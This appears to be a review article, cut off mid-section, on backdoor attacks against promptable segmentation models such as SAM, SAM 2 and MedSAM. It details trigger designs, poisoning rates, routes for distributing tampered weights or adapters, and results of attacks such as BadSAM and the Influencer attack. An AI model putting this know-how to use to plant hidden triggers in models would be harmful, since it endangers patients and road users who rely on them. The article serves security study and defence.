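# Backdoor attacks on promptable segmentation models

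## How promptable segmentation works and what a backdoor in it is

Image segmentation is the task of deciding which pixels of an image belong to which object. Hospitals use it to measure organs and tumours, and developers of self-driving cars use it to separate road from pedestrians. Many segmentation systems are fixed-class models, which give every pixel one label from a set list, such as road or car, and need no further instruction. A promptable segmentation model also needs a prompt, such as a click on an object or a box drawn round it, and returns a mask, a map that marks each pixel as belonging to that object or not. The best-known promptable models are the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in April 2023, and its successors.

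A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a small patch, a faint texture or a real object in the scene. A backdoored copy of SAM outlines objects normally in ordinary images, but when an image contains the trigger, it returns a target mask that the attacker chose in advance. If the target mask is empty, the object the user pointed at is missing from the result. Researchers first studied these attacks on fixed-class models, then on SAM and its video and medical versions.

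### One image and one box through SAM

SAM, introduced in *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023), has three parts: an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. The prompt could be, for example, a box that a dermatologist has drawn around a skin lesion in a photograph.

The image encoder runs first. SAM rescales the photograph and pads its shorter side to make it 1024 by 1024 pixels. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and relates them to one another. It turns the photograph into an image embedding, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with 256 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder runs once per image, without any information about what the user wants outlined.

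The prompt encoder represents a box by its top-left and bottom-right corners. It encodes each corner's position as a vector and adds a learned vector that identifies which corner it is, so the box becomes two vectors of 256 numbers each. A click becomes a single vector, built from its position and a learned marker for "object" or "background". A rough mask covers an area, so the prompt encoder passes it through a few small filters and adds the result to the image embedding.

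The mask decoder combines the image embedding with the prompt vectors. It places one more learned vector, the output token, alongside the prompt vectors and runs everything through two layers. In each layer, the vectors exchange information among themselves, take in information from the image embedding, and pass through a small network, and then the image embedding takes in information from the vectors. After the second layer, the decoder enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 positions, converts the output token into a short vector, and multiplies that vector with the numbers at each position to get one score per position. The software labels positions with a score above zero as lesion and enlarges this map to the size of the photograph.

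In symbols, with E for the image encoder, P for the prompt encoder and D for the mask decoder, the model f computes

f(x, r) = D(E(x), P(r))

for an image x and a prompt r. Mintun and colleagues chose this split for speed. The decoder needs less than 1% of the image encoder's computation, so once the embedding exists, each new click or box costs about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. The split also shapes what an attacker has to do. A trigger sits in the image and therefore enters through E, where it alters the same embedding for every possible prompt. The false mask has to come out of D, and there the user's box pulls the result back towards the real object.

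A prompt can be ambiguous, as when a user clicks on a shirt and may want either the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM therefore predicts three masks for a single click, estimates the quality of each, and normally selects the one with the highest estimate. An attacker may have retrained the decoder that produces both the masks and the estimates, so the estimates are not an independent check on tampering.

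Mintun and colleagues trained SAM on 11 million images with 1.1 billion masks. During training, a program simulated a user by picking a click or a box at random, comparing the predicted mask with the correct one, and adding clicks where the two differed. The aim was for SAM to produce a plausible mask for any prompt. The masks have no class labels, so SAM can outline a lesion without identifying it as one. An attacker can therefore only falsify the mask's shape, and cannot make SAM swap one label for another as a fixed-class model could be made to do.

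### Video, medical and text-prompted versions

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to video by adding a memory. After each frame, a memory encoder merges the frame's embedding with the predicted mask and stores the result in a memory bank. The model uses that bank to adjust the next frame's embedding before the decoder runs. According to *TinySAM 2* (2026), which describes a compressed version, SAM 2's bank always keeps the frame the user prompted and the six most recent frames. One click can thus be enough to outline an object throughout a video. In principle a false mask can also spread to later frames, because the memory encoder stores it like any other, although the retained prompted frame works against this. On a single image the bank is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM.

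The original SAM was designed on the assumption that a prompt always refers to something, so an empty mask from it should make a user suspicious. Because an object in a video may pass behind a wall, Ravi and colleagues gave SAM 2 an additional output that predicts whether the object is present in the current frame. SAM 2 therefore produces empty masks in normal use.

The medical versions mostly keep SAM's structure and change its weights. SAM was trained mainly on everyday photographs, and *MedicoSAM* (Archit, Freckmann and Pape, 2025) recounts that early tests found it performed worse than specialised models on tasks such as outlining the spine in MRI scans. MedSAM, the version that appears most often in the medical literature, was made by training SAM further on medical images. *Segment anything in medical images* describes a collection of 1,570,263 image-mask pairs from ten kinds of imaging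 and more than 30 types of cancer. The training used only boxes as prompts and updated the whole image encoder and mask decoder, but not the prompt encoder.

SAM-Med2D instead keeps the image encoder's original weights fixed and adds adapters, which are small trainable modules, between the encoder's layers. Its prompt encoder and decoder were trained in full, on smaller images of 256 by 256 pixels. In a simpler variant, only the decoder was trained. Archit and colleagues avoided adapters in their model, MedicoSAM, because extra layers would have made it incompatible with the annotation tools that people already use with SAM. These choices affect security because a hospital that downloads a model and retrains only the decoder keeps the image encoder unchanged, including any backdoor planted in it.

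Medical versions also depend heavily on the user's box. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports a test of MedSAM on microscope slides of tumours, scored by Dice, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. In one group of patients, MedSAM scored 0.79 when the box enclosed the tumour and 0.48 when it enclosed all the tissue on the slide. The tumour box alone, used as the mask, scored 0.74. Bad boxes therefore produce bad masks often enough that a clinician could plausibly blame the box for a failure caused by a backdoor trigger.

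The newest models also accept words. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added concept prompts, which can be a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example marked in the image, or both. SAM 3 then returns a mask for every matching object. It still accepts clicks, boxes and masks for individual objects, so a box around one dog can select just that dog or, when given as an example, every dog in the picture. SAM 3 also computes a single score for whether the concept occurs in the image at all and multiplies every candidate's score by it, so here too an empty result can be correct. Meta released an update, SAM 3.1, on 27 March 2026, according to the *SAM 3* release notes. It mainly adds faster tracking of many objects at once.

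For medical images, words have not replaced boxes. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM3*, retrained part of SAM 3 on medical images paired with short phrases. On breast ultrasound their model, MedSAM-3, reached a Dice of 0.27 from the phrase "breast tumour" alone and 0.78 from the phrase plus a box. The unmodified SAM 3, given only text, scored zero on three of their four datasets. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that skill in placing clicks and boxes does not carry over to a model that searches for concepts. Attack results obtained with clicks and boxes may not carry over either. (Readers of this literature should also watch the names: Liu and colleagues list MedSAM-2 and MedSAM2 as two separate models.)

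### A formal definition

Let T be the trigger function, which takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger in it, and let m be the attacker's target mask. A model f contains a backdoor if, for ordinary images x and prompts r,

f(x, r) ≈ the correct mask, and

f(T(x), r) ≈ m.

Under the first condition, clean performance (segmentation quality on images without the trigger) stays close to that of a model without a backdoor, so a buyer who tests only ordinary images finds nothing wrong. The second condition has to hold for many different prompts, because the attacker does not know where the victim will click or how tightly they will draw a box. A model that returns the target mask after a click but the correct mask after a box only partly meets this condition.

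T can paste a patch into a corner, blend in a texture, warp the image slightly or change its frequency content. For a real-world trigger, T represents putting an object in front of the camera. The target mask can be the same for every image or depend on the image.

Unlike a backdoor, an adversarial example perturbs the input and leaves the model untouched. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) used adversarial examples to attack an unmodified SAM. They added faint noise to a clean image and adjusted it step by step, within a fixed limit per pixel, until it disrupted the internal features that SAM's masks depend on. In the case they illustrate, overlap with the correct mask fell to 0.26. An older method could ruin the mask from a click prompt but leave the mask from a box prompt intact, so Long and colleagues targeted features that both masks depend on.

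To use adversarial noise, an attacker has to compute it, normally for each image and with access to the model or a similar one. A backdoor attacker prepares the trigger before the victim's image exists and can add it with almost no computation, but must have influenced the model before the victim began to use it. A backdoor exists only in the tampered model and models derived from it, so replacing them with a trustworthy model removes it. Downloading a fresh copy of SAM doesn't protect against adversarial noise, because every genuine copy has the same weakness.

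### Two meanings of "prompt"

In the definition above, r is a spatial prompt, which is a click, box or rough mask that a person or program supplies for each image. In the same literature, "prompt" can also mean a learned prompt, a small set of trained numbers that developers add to a model's input to adapt it to a task while the model's own weights stay fixed. A learned prompt stays the same from image to image and is in practice part of the model. If θ is the model's weights and φ is the learned prompt, the full expression is f(x, r; θ, φ).

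Both kinds of prompt occur in one experiment in *When Adaptation Hurts* (Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues, 2026), which adapts MedSAM to photographs of skin lesions and does not study backdoors. Every version of the model received a box for each image. Some versions also used visual prompt tuning, in which the team inserted ten learned vectors either only at the start of the image encoder or at each of its twelve blocks. These versions had 4.1 to 4.2 million trainable parameters, but about 4.1 million of those were in the mask decoder, which the team trained alongside the vectors, so the learned prompt was only a small part of the total. Retraining MedSAM's encoder and decoder in full involved 93.7 million.

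Confusing the two meanings of "prompt" causes real problems when comparing security papers. A "prompt-agnostic" attack on SAM 2 works whether the user clicks or draws a box, while an "infected prompt" is a learned prompt that carries a backdoor. An attacker ordinarily can't tamper with a box that a radiologist draws on the spot, but can tamper with a learned prompt because it is a file that one person makes and another downloads. A text concept such as "polyp" is like a spatial prompt in this respect, because the user supplies it at the time of use.

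### Two routes in

An attacker can poison someone else's training data by adding the trigger to some images, pairing them with falsified masks and getting the pairs into a dataset. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. The attacker controls only those samples. The victim chooses the model, the training objective and the length of training, and the attacker may know none of these in advance. The victim also has all the poisoned samples, and anyone who opens one can see that an empty mask beside an obvious lesion is wrong. But the training sets for medical models can be very large. MedSAM's has well over a million masks and SAM-Med2D's has 20 million, both drawn largely from previously published material. Few people will inspect individual samples in datasets this large, so a falsified sample in a small public dataset could pass into a much larger one without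 anyone checking it closely.

The other route is for the attacker to train the model and publish it. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who takes a public model, fine-tunes it on an altered public dataset, and uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face. This attacker controls all of training, including the objective. Zhang and colleagues used this control because ordinary poisoned samples had almost no effect on SAM 2. The victim receives the weights and a description. They can measure clean performance and control the prompts and any later retraining, but they don't know the trigger or the target mask and have no training data to inspect. Zhang and colleagues consider the scenario realistic because providers in sensitive fields often release weights but withhold the data for privacy or ownership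 reasons.

An adapter or a learned prompt can carry a backdoor into a system whose main weights are genuine. Haralovic and colleagues placed adapters throughout MedSAM with a total of 4.4 million parameters, under 5% of the number that full retraining changed. A user who has verified the base model may check such an add-on much less carefully.

Meta's official download page for the model, *SAM 3.1* on Hugging Face, asks for contact details before granting access, and other accounts on the site offer copies. AEmotionStudio's *SAM 3.1* mirror includes one file that its owner describes as byte-for-byte identical to Meta's, which anyone with the original can check by comparing checksums. *SAM 3.1 Multiplex (ConvRot INT8)* is a compressed version made from another party's repackaging of the model. Compression changes the stored numbers, so a checksum cannot show that this file came from Meta's.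 Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with either copy. The mirror also recommends safetensors, a safer file format that prevents a file from running hidden code when a program loads it. The format does not protect against the type of backdoor described here, because that backdoor consists entirely of the values of the weights.

Whichever route the attacker takes, they still have to get the trigger into an image that the victim will process, which requires access to the image files or to the scene in front of the camera.

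### Measuring segmentation and attack success

Two measures of overlap appear throughout this field. With P for the predicted mask, G for the correct one, and vertical bars for the number of pixels in a mask,

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Dice = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pixels the two masks share divided by the number that either contains. Dice divides the shared pixels by the average size of the two masks. Suppose the skin lesion covers 400 pixels, the model predicts 380, and 360 of these are correct. The two masks together cover 400 + 380 − 360 = 420 pixels, so IoU is 360/420 = 0.857. Their average size is 390 pixels, so Dice is 360/390 = 0.923. Dice is never lower than IoU for the same pair of masks, which matters when comparing medical papers, which usually report Dice, with video papers, which usually report IoU.

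The attack success rate (ASR) has no agreed definition. Zhang and colleagues use two. When the target mask is empty, they report the share of video frames for which the model outputs no object pixels. When the target is a shape, they average the IoU between the output and that shape over the frames. An ASR of 60% therefore means under the first definition that the object disappeared completely from 60% of frames, and under the second that the average IoU with the target was 0.6, perhaps without a single exact match. Studies of fixed-class models often report the share of the attacked class's pixels to which the model gives the attacker's label. Long and colleagues, whose adversarial noise has no target mask, call an attack successful if the output's IoU with SAM's own mask for the clean image drops below 0.5 with both a click prompt and a box prompt.

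If an attacker who wants an empty mask adds the trigger to the photograph of the lesion, the model might output five stray pixels in a corner of the image. The mask no longer includes the lesion, but it isn't empty, so whether the attack succeeded depends on the rule used to judge it.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Output entirely empty (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 pixels remain | Failure |
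| Overlap with the target mask, if applied to an empty target | IoU = 0/5 = 0 | Failure |
| Share of lesion pixels relabelled as background | 400/400 | 100% success |
| IoU with the clean output below 0.5 (Long and colleagues) | IoU = 0/385 = 0 | Success, if a click gives a similar result |

The overlap rule can't score a perfect attack with an empty target, because neither the output nor the target contains any pixels and IoU becomes 0/0. Empty targets therefore need their own rule, but the strict version, which requires a completely empty output, counts near-misses as failures even though they would be just as harmful to a patient. Routine clean-up can also change the result. When Mintun and colleagues generated SAM's training masks automatically, they deleted every isolated fragment smaller than 100 pixels. Clinical software that did the same would delete the five stray pixels and turn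 a failed attack into a successful one.

A clean model can also have an ASR above zero. On DAVIS, a standard set of test videos, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.1% for a clean SAM 2 prompted with a click, because the model sometimes returned an empty mask. A clean model's ASR can be higher when the target is a shape rather than an empty mask. If the target is a disc of 500 pixels and the clean model's 380-pixel mask of the lesion shares 120 pixels with it, the IoU is 120/760, which gives an ASR of 16% on that image. Papers should therefore report a clean model's ASR alongside the backdoored model's. The Dice score between the triggered output and the correct mask, which is 0 for the five stray pixels, directly shows the damage to the patient's measurement, whatever the attacker's target.

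## From ordinary segmentation networks to the first poisoned SAM, 2021 to 2024

Backdoor research on images began with classifiers, which assign a single label to a whole image. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that much later work builds on, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to one chosen class. The trained classifier then picks that class whenever the patch appears and works normally otherwise.

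The same method works for segmentation, but a label now gives a class for every pixel, more than half a million in a 512 by 1,024 image, so the attacker has to choose which pixels to relabel. To make cars disappear, for example, the attacker relabels the car pixels as road and leaves the rest correct. The trained model then has to make the same change, and only that change, in images it has never seen, even if the trigger is on a wall across the street.

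According to *ConSeg* (2025), which introduces a later attack, backdooring a segmentation model is harder than backdooring a classifier because the attacker usually has to change the label of every pixel in the attacked class, and because segmentation models are more complex. The attack is possible because a segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. For example, a grey patch is more likely to be part of a car if there is road beneath it. A trigger elsewhere in the image can exploit this to change a pixel's label.

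### The Hidden Backdoor Attack

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, tried two ways of falsifying the labels used to train three fixed-class networks on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. One was a direct copy of BadNets, in which every training image with the trigger received the same label map, taken from a randomly chosen road scene. The backdoored model was supposed to return that map for any image with the trigger.

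Their own method, the fine-grained attack, relabels only the pixels of chosen classes. The attacker specifies the changes in a matrix A with one row and one column per class. Each row contains a single 1, and A_ij = 1 means pixels of true class i receive the label j. A class that keeps its label has its 1 on the diagonal. In the main example, "person" became "palm" and all other labels stayed correct, so the false map differed from image to image.

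The trigger was a black line eight pixels wide. Li and colleagues also tried real objects already in the images as triggers, so they had to change only the labels. With a wall as the trigger, they relabelled the people in every training image that contained a wall.

With the black line, the three models labelled 78% to 83% of person pixels as palm, while clean models labelled none that way. Mean IoU on ordinary images did not fall. With a wall as the trigger, the models labelled 72% to 76% of person pixels as palm. These attacks needed a lot of poisoned data, nearly 20% of the training set. The single road scene was easier to teach, because a model can learn one fixed answer without working out where the people are. With the black line, 97% to 99% of pixels received the label from the attacker's map, against about 9% for clean models.

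Li and colleagues also argued, without testing it, that their attacks would escape defences that reconstruct a trigger for each possible target. With K classes, a defender would have to check about K² pairs of classes for the fine-grained attack, and K^(W×H) possible maps for the BadNets copy, where W and H are the image's width and height. Checking that many maps is infeasible, but checking the pairs is possible with enough computing time, and a defence of this type for segmentation appeared two years later.

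### Choosing the victim by placing the trigger

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023) introduced that defence, Segment Cleanse, alongside a new attack in *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation*. In the Hidden Backdoor Attack, the attacker must choose the victim class before training. The object-free attack (OFBA) is so named because it lets the attacker choose the victim class later. During training, the attacker varies both the victim class and the trigger's position but keeps the same target class. The trigger's position then determines the victim class, as Brosch and Maag (2026) explain in *RePAIR*. If the target class is road, a patch on a car makes the model label car pixels as road, and a patch on a pedestrian does the same to pedestrian pixels.

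However, the trigger has to be on the victim, which is easy to arrange in an image file but much harder in traffic. Segment Cleanse reconstructs candidate triggers for objects and then retrains the model to remove the backdoor, which requires clean data.

### The Influencer Backdoor Attack

Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, wanted an attack that someone could carry out in a street with a printed picture. The attacker can only poison training data. They used a Hello Kitty image as the trigger and never placed it on the victim. In the basic version, the attacker puts the trigger at a random position on another object, such as the pavement, and relabels all victim pixels as the target class.

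Lan and colleagues proposed two improvements. Nearest-neighbour injection puts the trigger as close as possible to the victim's pixels in the poisoned training images, so that the model can connect the two more easily. Pixel random labelling leaves the trigger at a random position and adds noise to the labels. It picks 50,000 pixels outside the victim and gives each the label of a random class that occurs in the same image. According to them, the model can only reduce its error on these pixels by taking in more of the image, which makes it more sensitive to a distant trigger. The noise also makes the attack harder to hide, because on the street images it affects almost a tenth of all pixels and would be visible as speckles in the label maps.

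In the experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, a general dataset with 21 classes, the attack made the model label people as background. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it made the model label cars as road, using a trigger of 55 by 55 pixels that covered about 0.6% of the image. ASR here means the share of victim pixels that the model assigns to the target class. The table shows ASR for DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, on Cityscapes. Distances are measured in pixels from the centre of the trigger to the edge of the nearest car at the time of the attack.

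| Version of the attack | 1% poisoned, distance 0–60 | 1% poisoned, distance 120–150 | 5% poisoned, distance 0–60 | 5% poisoned, distance 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.7% | 24.0% | 62.1% | 54.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour injection | 54.9% | 9.4% | 82.5% | 45.6% |
| Pixel random labelling | 66.9% | 65.2% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

Nearest-neighbour injection does worse than the basic attack at long range because it trains the model only on triggers next to cars. Combining it with pixel random labelling did not help. At a 5% poisoning rate, the combination reached 94.2% near the car and 46.3% far away, apparently because the model learned the nearby connection first, which left little training pressure to learn the distant one. The exact figures are less certain than the ranking, since an appendix gives 83.6% instead of 90.8% for pixel random labelling at the longest distance.

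The attacks barely changed performance on ordinary Cityscapes images, where mean IoU was 73.6% for the clean model and between 72.5% and 73.5% for the backdoored ones. The clean model's ASR was 0.13%. On PASCAL VOC, poisoning 3% of the images gave the basic attack an ASR of 24% and pixel random labelling an ASR of 90%. SegFormer, the one transformer in the study, was easier to attack than the convolutional networks. At a 1% poisoning rate on Cityscapes, the basic attack reached 63% on it. Lan and colleagues put this down to the transformer's wider view of the image. SAM's image encoder is also a transformer, though their experiments did not include it.

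Larger triggers also worked better. With 10% of Cityscapes poisoned, a 25-by-25-pixel trigger had practically no effect, while the attack success rate was 14% with a 30-by-30 trigger and 73% with a 55-by-55 trigger.

For the street test, the team printed the trigger on a sheet 841 mm square and put it on roads, trees and posts. They filmed each scene with and without the trigger and extracted 265 frames. The basic attack changed 60% of car pixels to road, while nearest-neighbour injection and pixel random labelling each changed 64%. At the same 10% poisoning rate, the digital versions had reached 72%, 87% and 95% respectively, so most of the advantage of the improved methods disappeared outdoors. The reference labels in this test came from a clean model rather than human annotators, which adds some error.

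Lan and colleagues also reran the older attacks on Cityscapes. The black-line attack had a success rate of only 35% at a 5% poisoning rate, well below the 78% to 83% that Li and colleagues had measured on another dataset with about four times as much poisoning. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also describes the 2021 attack's success rates as low. The object-free attack reached 60% at a stated poisoning rate of 10%, but the Influencer results in the same comparison match those given for 5% elsewhere in the paper, so it is unclear whether the two attacks used the same amount of poisoned data. When the team briefly tested countermeasures, retraining on enough clean images weakened the Influencer attack considerably.

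*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) criticises all three attacks for covering only the case where an object turns into background, but Li and colleagues turned people into palms, and Lan and colleagues turned buses into trucks with an ASR of 75%. A fairer criticism is that the Hidden Backdoor and Influencer attacks affect every object of the victim class at once, so an attacker cannot remove one car and leave another. The question of targeting single objects is different for SAM, because SAM has no classes and the user has already picked out one object.

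### BadSAM

The first backdoor attack on SAM, *BadSAM* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2023), appeared within weeks of the model's release. SAM does badly on some specialised tasks, so people look for customised versions online. *BadSAM* assumes an attacker who publishes such a version, truthfully advertises it as better at a particular task, and hides a backdoor in it. The attacker can read SAM's weights and run the model but lacks the resources to retrain all of it, and so trains adapters instead.

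The task was finding camouflaged objects, such as an animal whose markings match the ground it lies on. Guan and colleagues copied the method from *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SAM-Adapter for this task. SAM-Adapter keeps the image encoder's original weights fixed and attaches an adapter to each encoder layer. The adapters take information computed from the image, including its fine edges and textures, and pass it through a few trainable layers into the encoder. Chen and colleagues also retrained the mask decoder. On CAMO, a set of 1,250 photographs of camouflaged objects, SAM-Adapter's structure score was 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the original SAM.

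To plant the backdoor, Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CAMO training images, which would be about 100 of the 1,000 in the standard training set. They put a Hello-Kitty-style icon in the lower right corner of each, scaled to 15% of the image's width and height, and replaced the correct mask with one that marked only the icon. Then they trained the adapters on the mixture of clean and poisoned images, using the smallest version of SAM.

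The two published versions of the paper differ on whether SAM's decoder was trained along with the adapters. In the 2023 version, only the adapters change and all of SAM's own weights stay fixed. In the short version that Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) presented at the AAAI conference, the decoder was trainable as well. If the decoder was trained, removing the adapters might leave part of the backdoor behind, in which case a victim would have to replace the decoder too.

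The results use three scores. The structure score, from *Structure-measure* (2017), averages two comparisons between the predicted and the correct mask, one based on the object and one on regions of the image. The alignment score also measures similarity, and higher is better for both. Mean absolute error is the average difference per pixel, from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For triggered images, the "correct" mask is the attacker's mask of the icon.

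| Model and test images | Structure score | Alignment score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SAM-Adapter, clean images | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| BadSAM, clean images | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| BadSAM, triggered images | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A user who tested BadSAM on ordinary photographs would not notice the backdoor, because the 0.02 loss in structure score is small compared with the gain over the original SAM. On triggered images, the model performs the attacker's task better than its official one.

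The attacker's task is much easier, though. The icon looks the same and sits in the same corner in every triggered image, so the target mask is nearly constant, like the single road scene that Li and colleagues' models learned readily. A cartoon figure with sharp outlines is also among the easiest things for SAM to segment, while a camouflaged animal is among the hardest. Finally, the model has to mark the trigger's own pixels, and the trigger's only effect at a distance is to remove the animal from the mask, whereas the trigger in the Influencer attack had to change the labels of a car some distance away.

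The mean absolute error of 0.01 is weak evidence that the model outlines the icon. An icon 15% as wide and 15% as high as the image covers at most 2.25% of its pixels, so a model that marked nothing would have an error of about 0.02. The low error does suggest that the animal is mostly gone from the output, because a mask that still included it would usually differ from the target by much more. The structure score of 0.92 is better evidence that the model outlines the icon. However, a clean SAM-Adapter might also mark part of such a conspicuous cartoon, and the results don't include one tested on triggered images, so it is unclear how much of the 0.92 comes from the backdoor.

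BadSAM also appears to have used no user prompts. Chen and colleagues state that they fed no prompts into SAM's mask decoder, and Guan and colleagues, who followed their design, mention no clicks or boxes. Chen and colleagues call the adapters' output a "prompt", but the model computes it from the image. BadSAM shows that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor in SAM's architecture, but it does not test whether a trigger can override a box that a user has drawn around the animal. In later experiments on SAM 2, Zhang and colleagues found that a box or mask prompt makes it harder to impose a false mask. Researchers still disagree about whether simple poisoning works on models that take such prompts.

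Guan and colleagues tested one trigger at one poisoning rate on one dataset, and did not test any defences. They described the experiments as preliminary and called for research on defences and less conspicuous triggers.

### A backdoor that depends on the example

In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) attacked one of the vision models that take a different kind of prompt, an example image together with its answer. The model receives a grid of four images. The top row holds the example, such as a photograph and its segmentation drawn in colours. The bottom row holds the user's photograph and an empty space, which the model fills in by following the example. If the example shows a rainy picture and the same picture without rain, the model removes the rain from the user's photograph. It learned to follow examples by filling in hidden parts of such grids.

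Unlike in BadSAM, the prompt is present in this attack and affects the outcome. The trigger is a green square in the top left corner of the user's photograph, scaled to 10% of the input size, and the attacker's target is a completely green output. The attacker does not alter the example. To attack a single task, Abad and colleagues continued training a trained model on that task's data, with the trigger and the green answer in 25% of the grids. The model could then learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears with an example of segmentation. If c is the example and T(x) is the triggered photograph, f(T(x), c) should be green when c shows segmentation and correct when c shows anything else.

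To make the attack work across many tasks, the researchers poisoned two tasks one after the other, so that the trigger appeared with more than one kind of example. They hoped the model would treat the trigger as a task of its own and respond to it whatever the example showed. Both attacks needed few poisoned samples. The smallest, on brightening dark photographs, used 121, equal to 0.06% of the number of samples in the model's original training.

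The table gives the mean IoU for two kinds of segmentation. Scene segmentation labels every pixel. The model was not trained on single-object segmentation, which is closer to what SAM does.

| Poisoned task | Scene, clean image | Scene, with trigger | Single object, clean image | Single object, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | – | 0.73 | – |
| Scene segmentation | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
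| Brightening | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Rain removal | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Segmentation, then brightening | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Segmentation, then rain removal | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Brightening, then segmentation | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Rain removal, then segmentation | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Rain removal, then brightening | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

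When the attacker poisoned scene segmentation, the model almost completely failed at that task on triggered images. Single-object segmentation also collapsed, even though the attacker had never poisoned it, and the model's distance estimates became about four times less accurate. Abad and colleagues think the backdoor spreads between tasks that depend on similar features. Backdoors planted through the brightening and rain-removal tasks did not affect segmentation.

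The attack on many tasks was also less general than its name, "task-agnostic", suggests. When neither of the two poisoned tasks was segmentation, the trigger hardly affected segmentation. The order of poisoning also mattered. Poisoning rain removal first and segmentation second left single-object segmentation intact, while the reverse order reduced its score to zero. The broader attack also harmed performance on clean images, where single-object segmentation fell from 0.73 to 0.57 in the most damaging case, a drop that a careful buyer could notice. These scores measure how much worse the output becomes, not how green it is, so they show damage to the output more directly than the attacker's control over it.

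Abad and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean data (fine-tuning) for five epochs, or passes through the data. They first assumed the defender knew which task the attacker had poisoned. For scene segmentation, fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of the task's data made almost no difference, and the trigger still cut performance by 88%. With all of the data, the trigger cut performance by 73%, to a mean IoU of about 0.13. It still cut single-object segmentation performance by 89%.

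The paper describes fine-tuning as successful on the simpler tasks, but its figures only partly support this. For rain removal, fine-tuning on all the data reduced the loss the trigger caused in structural similarity, a measure of image quality, from about 53% to 16%. For brightening, the loss fell only from 36% to 34%. Fine-tuning was less effective when the defender guessed the wrong task. If the attacker had poisoned rain removal and the defender fine-tuned on segmentation data, the trigger still reduced structural similarity by 44%. Abad and colleagues expect that longer training would eventually erase the backdoor, but many users would lack the resources for it.

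The remaining countermeasure was to choose a better example. The team tried 485 examples on the model with the brightening backdoor. The model's output quality was about 22 decibels on clean photographs, but between 7.2 and 7.5 on triggered ones, depending on the example. The team did not repeat this test on segmentation.

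## Why simple poisoning failed on SAM 2, and the two-stage attack of December 2025

BadSAM left open whether a trigger can override a click or a box that the user supplies. In December 2025, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this on SAM 2 and found that ordinary poisoning hardly worked. They then developed an attack that did work, BadVSFM, which retrains SAM 2's image encoder and mask decoder in separate stages. (VSFM stands for "video segmentation foundation model".)

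### Four standard triggers with almost no effect

The team took four triggers from earlier research. The BadNets trigger is a solid-coloured square in the bottom right corner of the frame. The blended trigger mixes a faint random texture into the same corner. WaNet slightly warps the whole frame. FIBA, which comes from medical imaging research, alters the frame's low-frequency content, meaning the gradual changes in brightness and colour across it. For each trigger, the team retrained the base-plus version of SAM 2 on data in which 5% of the samples had the trigger and an empty target mask.

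The tests used two video datasets, DAVIS with 150 videos and LVOS with 720. Every frame of the triggered test videos contained the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) was the share of frames in which the model output no object pixels. On DAVIS with a click prompt, the four poisoned models had ASRs between 3.4% and 4.0%, compared with 2.1% for a clean SAM 2. The poisoned models' ASR was 0% on DAVIS with a box or mask prompt, and 0% on LVOS with every type of prompt.

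The trigger may not have caused even the small difference on DAVIS. Poisoning also lowered the models' mean IoU with a click on ordinary frames from 0.64 to between 0.41 and 0.43, and a weaker model may return more empty masks.

This failure at a 5% poisoning rate doesn't rule out success at a higher one. Li and colleagues poisoned nearly 20% of their training set, and Lan and colleagues up to 10%. The attacker in the SAM 2 scenario trains the model, so they could poison as much of the data as they liked. The scoring rule is also strict, because a mask that shrank to a few stray pixels would count as a failed attack. *Poisoning the Pixels*, by a different team (Zhang and colleagues), reports an ASR of about 91% on a smaller SAM 2, but it uses optimised triggers and still images, and defines ASR as a share of pixels.

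### Why the poisoned model ignored the trigger

To find out what had gone wrong, Zhang, Sun and colleagues examined gradients. The gradient for a training sample describes how the model's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that sample. If g₁ is the image encoder's gradient for a clean frame and g₂ its gradient for the same frame with the trigger, their cosine similarity is

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

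A value of 1 means that both samples push the encoder's weights in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. In a network with millions of weights, two unrelated directions would have a cosine close to 0.

For SAM 2 with the BadNets patch, the cosine had a mean of 0.285 and a median of 0.262, and it was negative for only 4.8% of the pairs. The team concludes that ordinary poisoning trains the encoder to treat clean and triggered frames alike, so it never forms a separate representation of the trigger.

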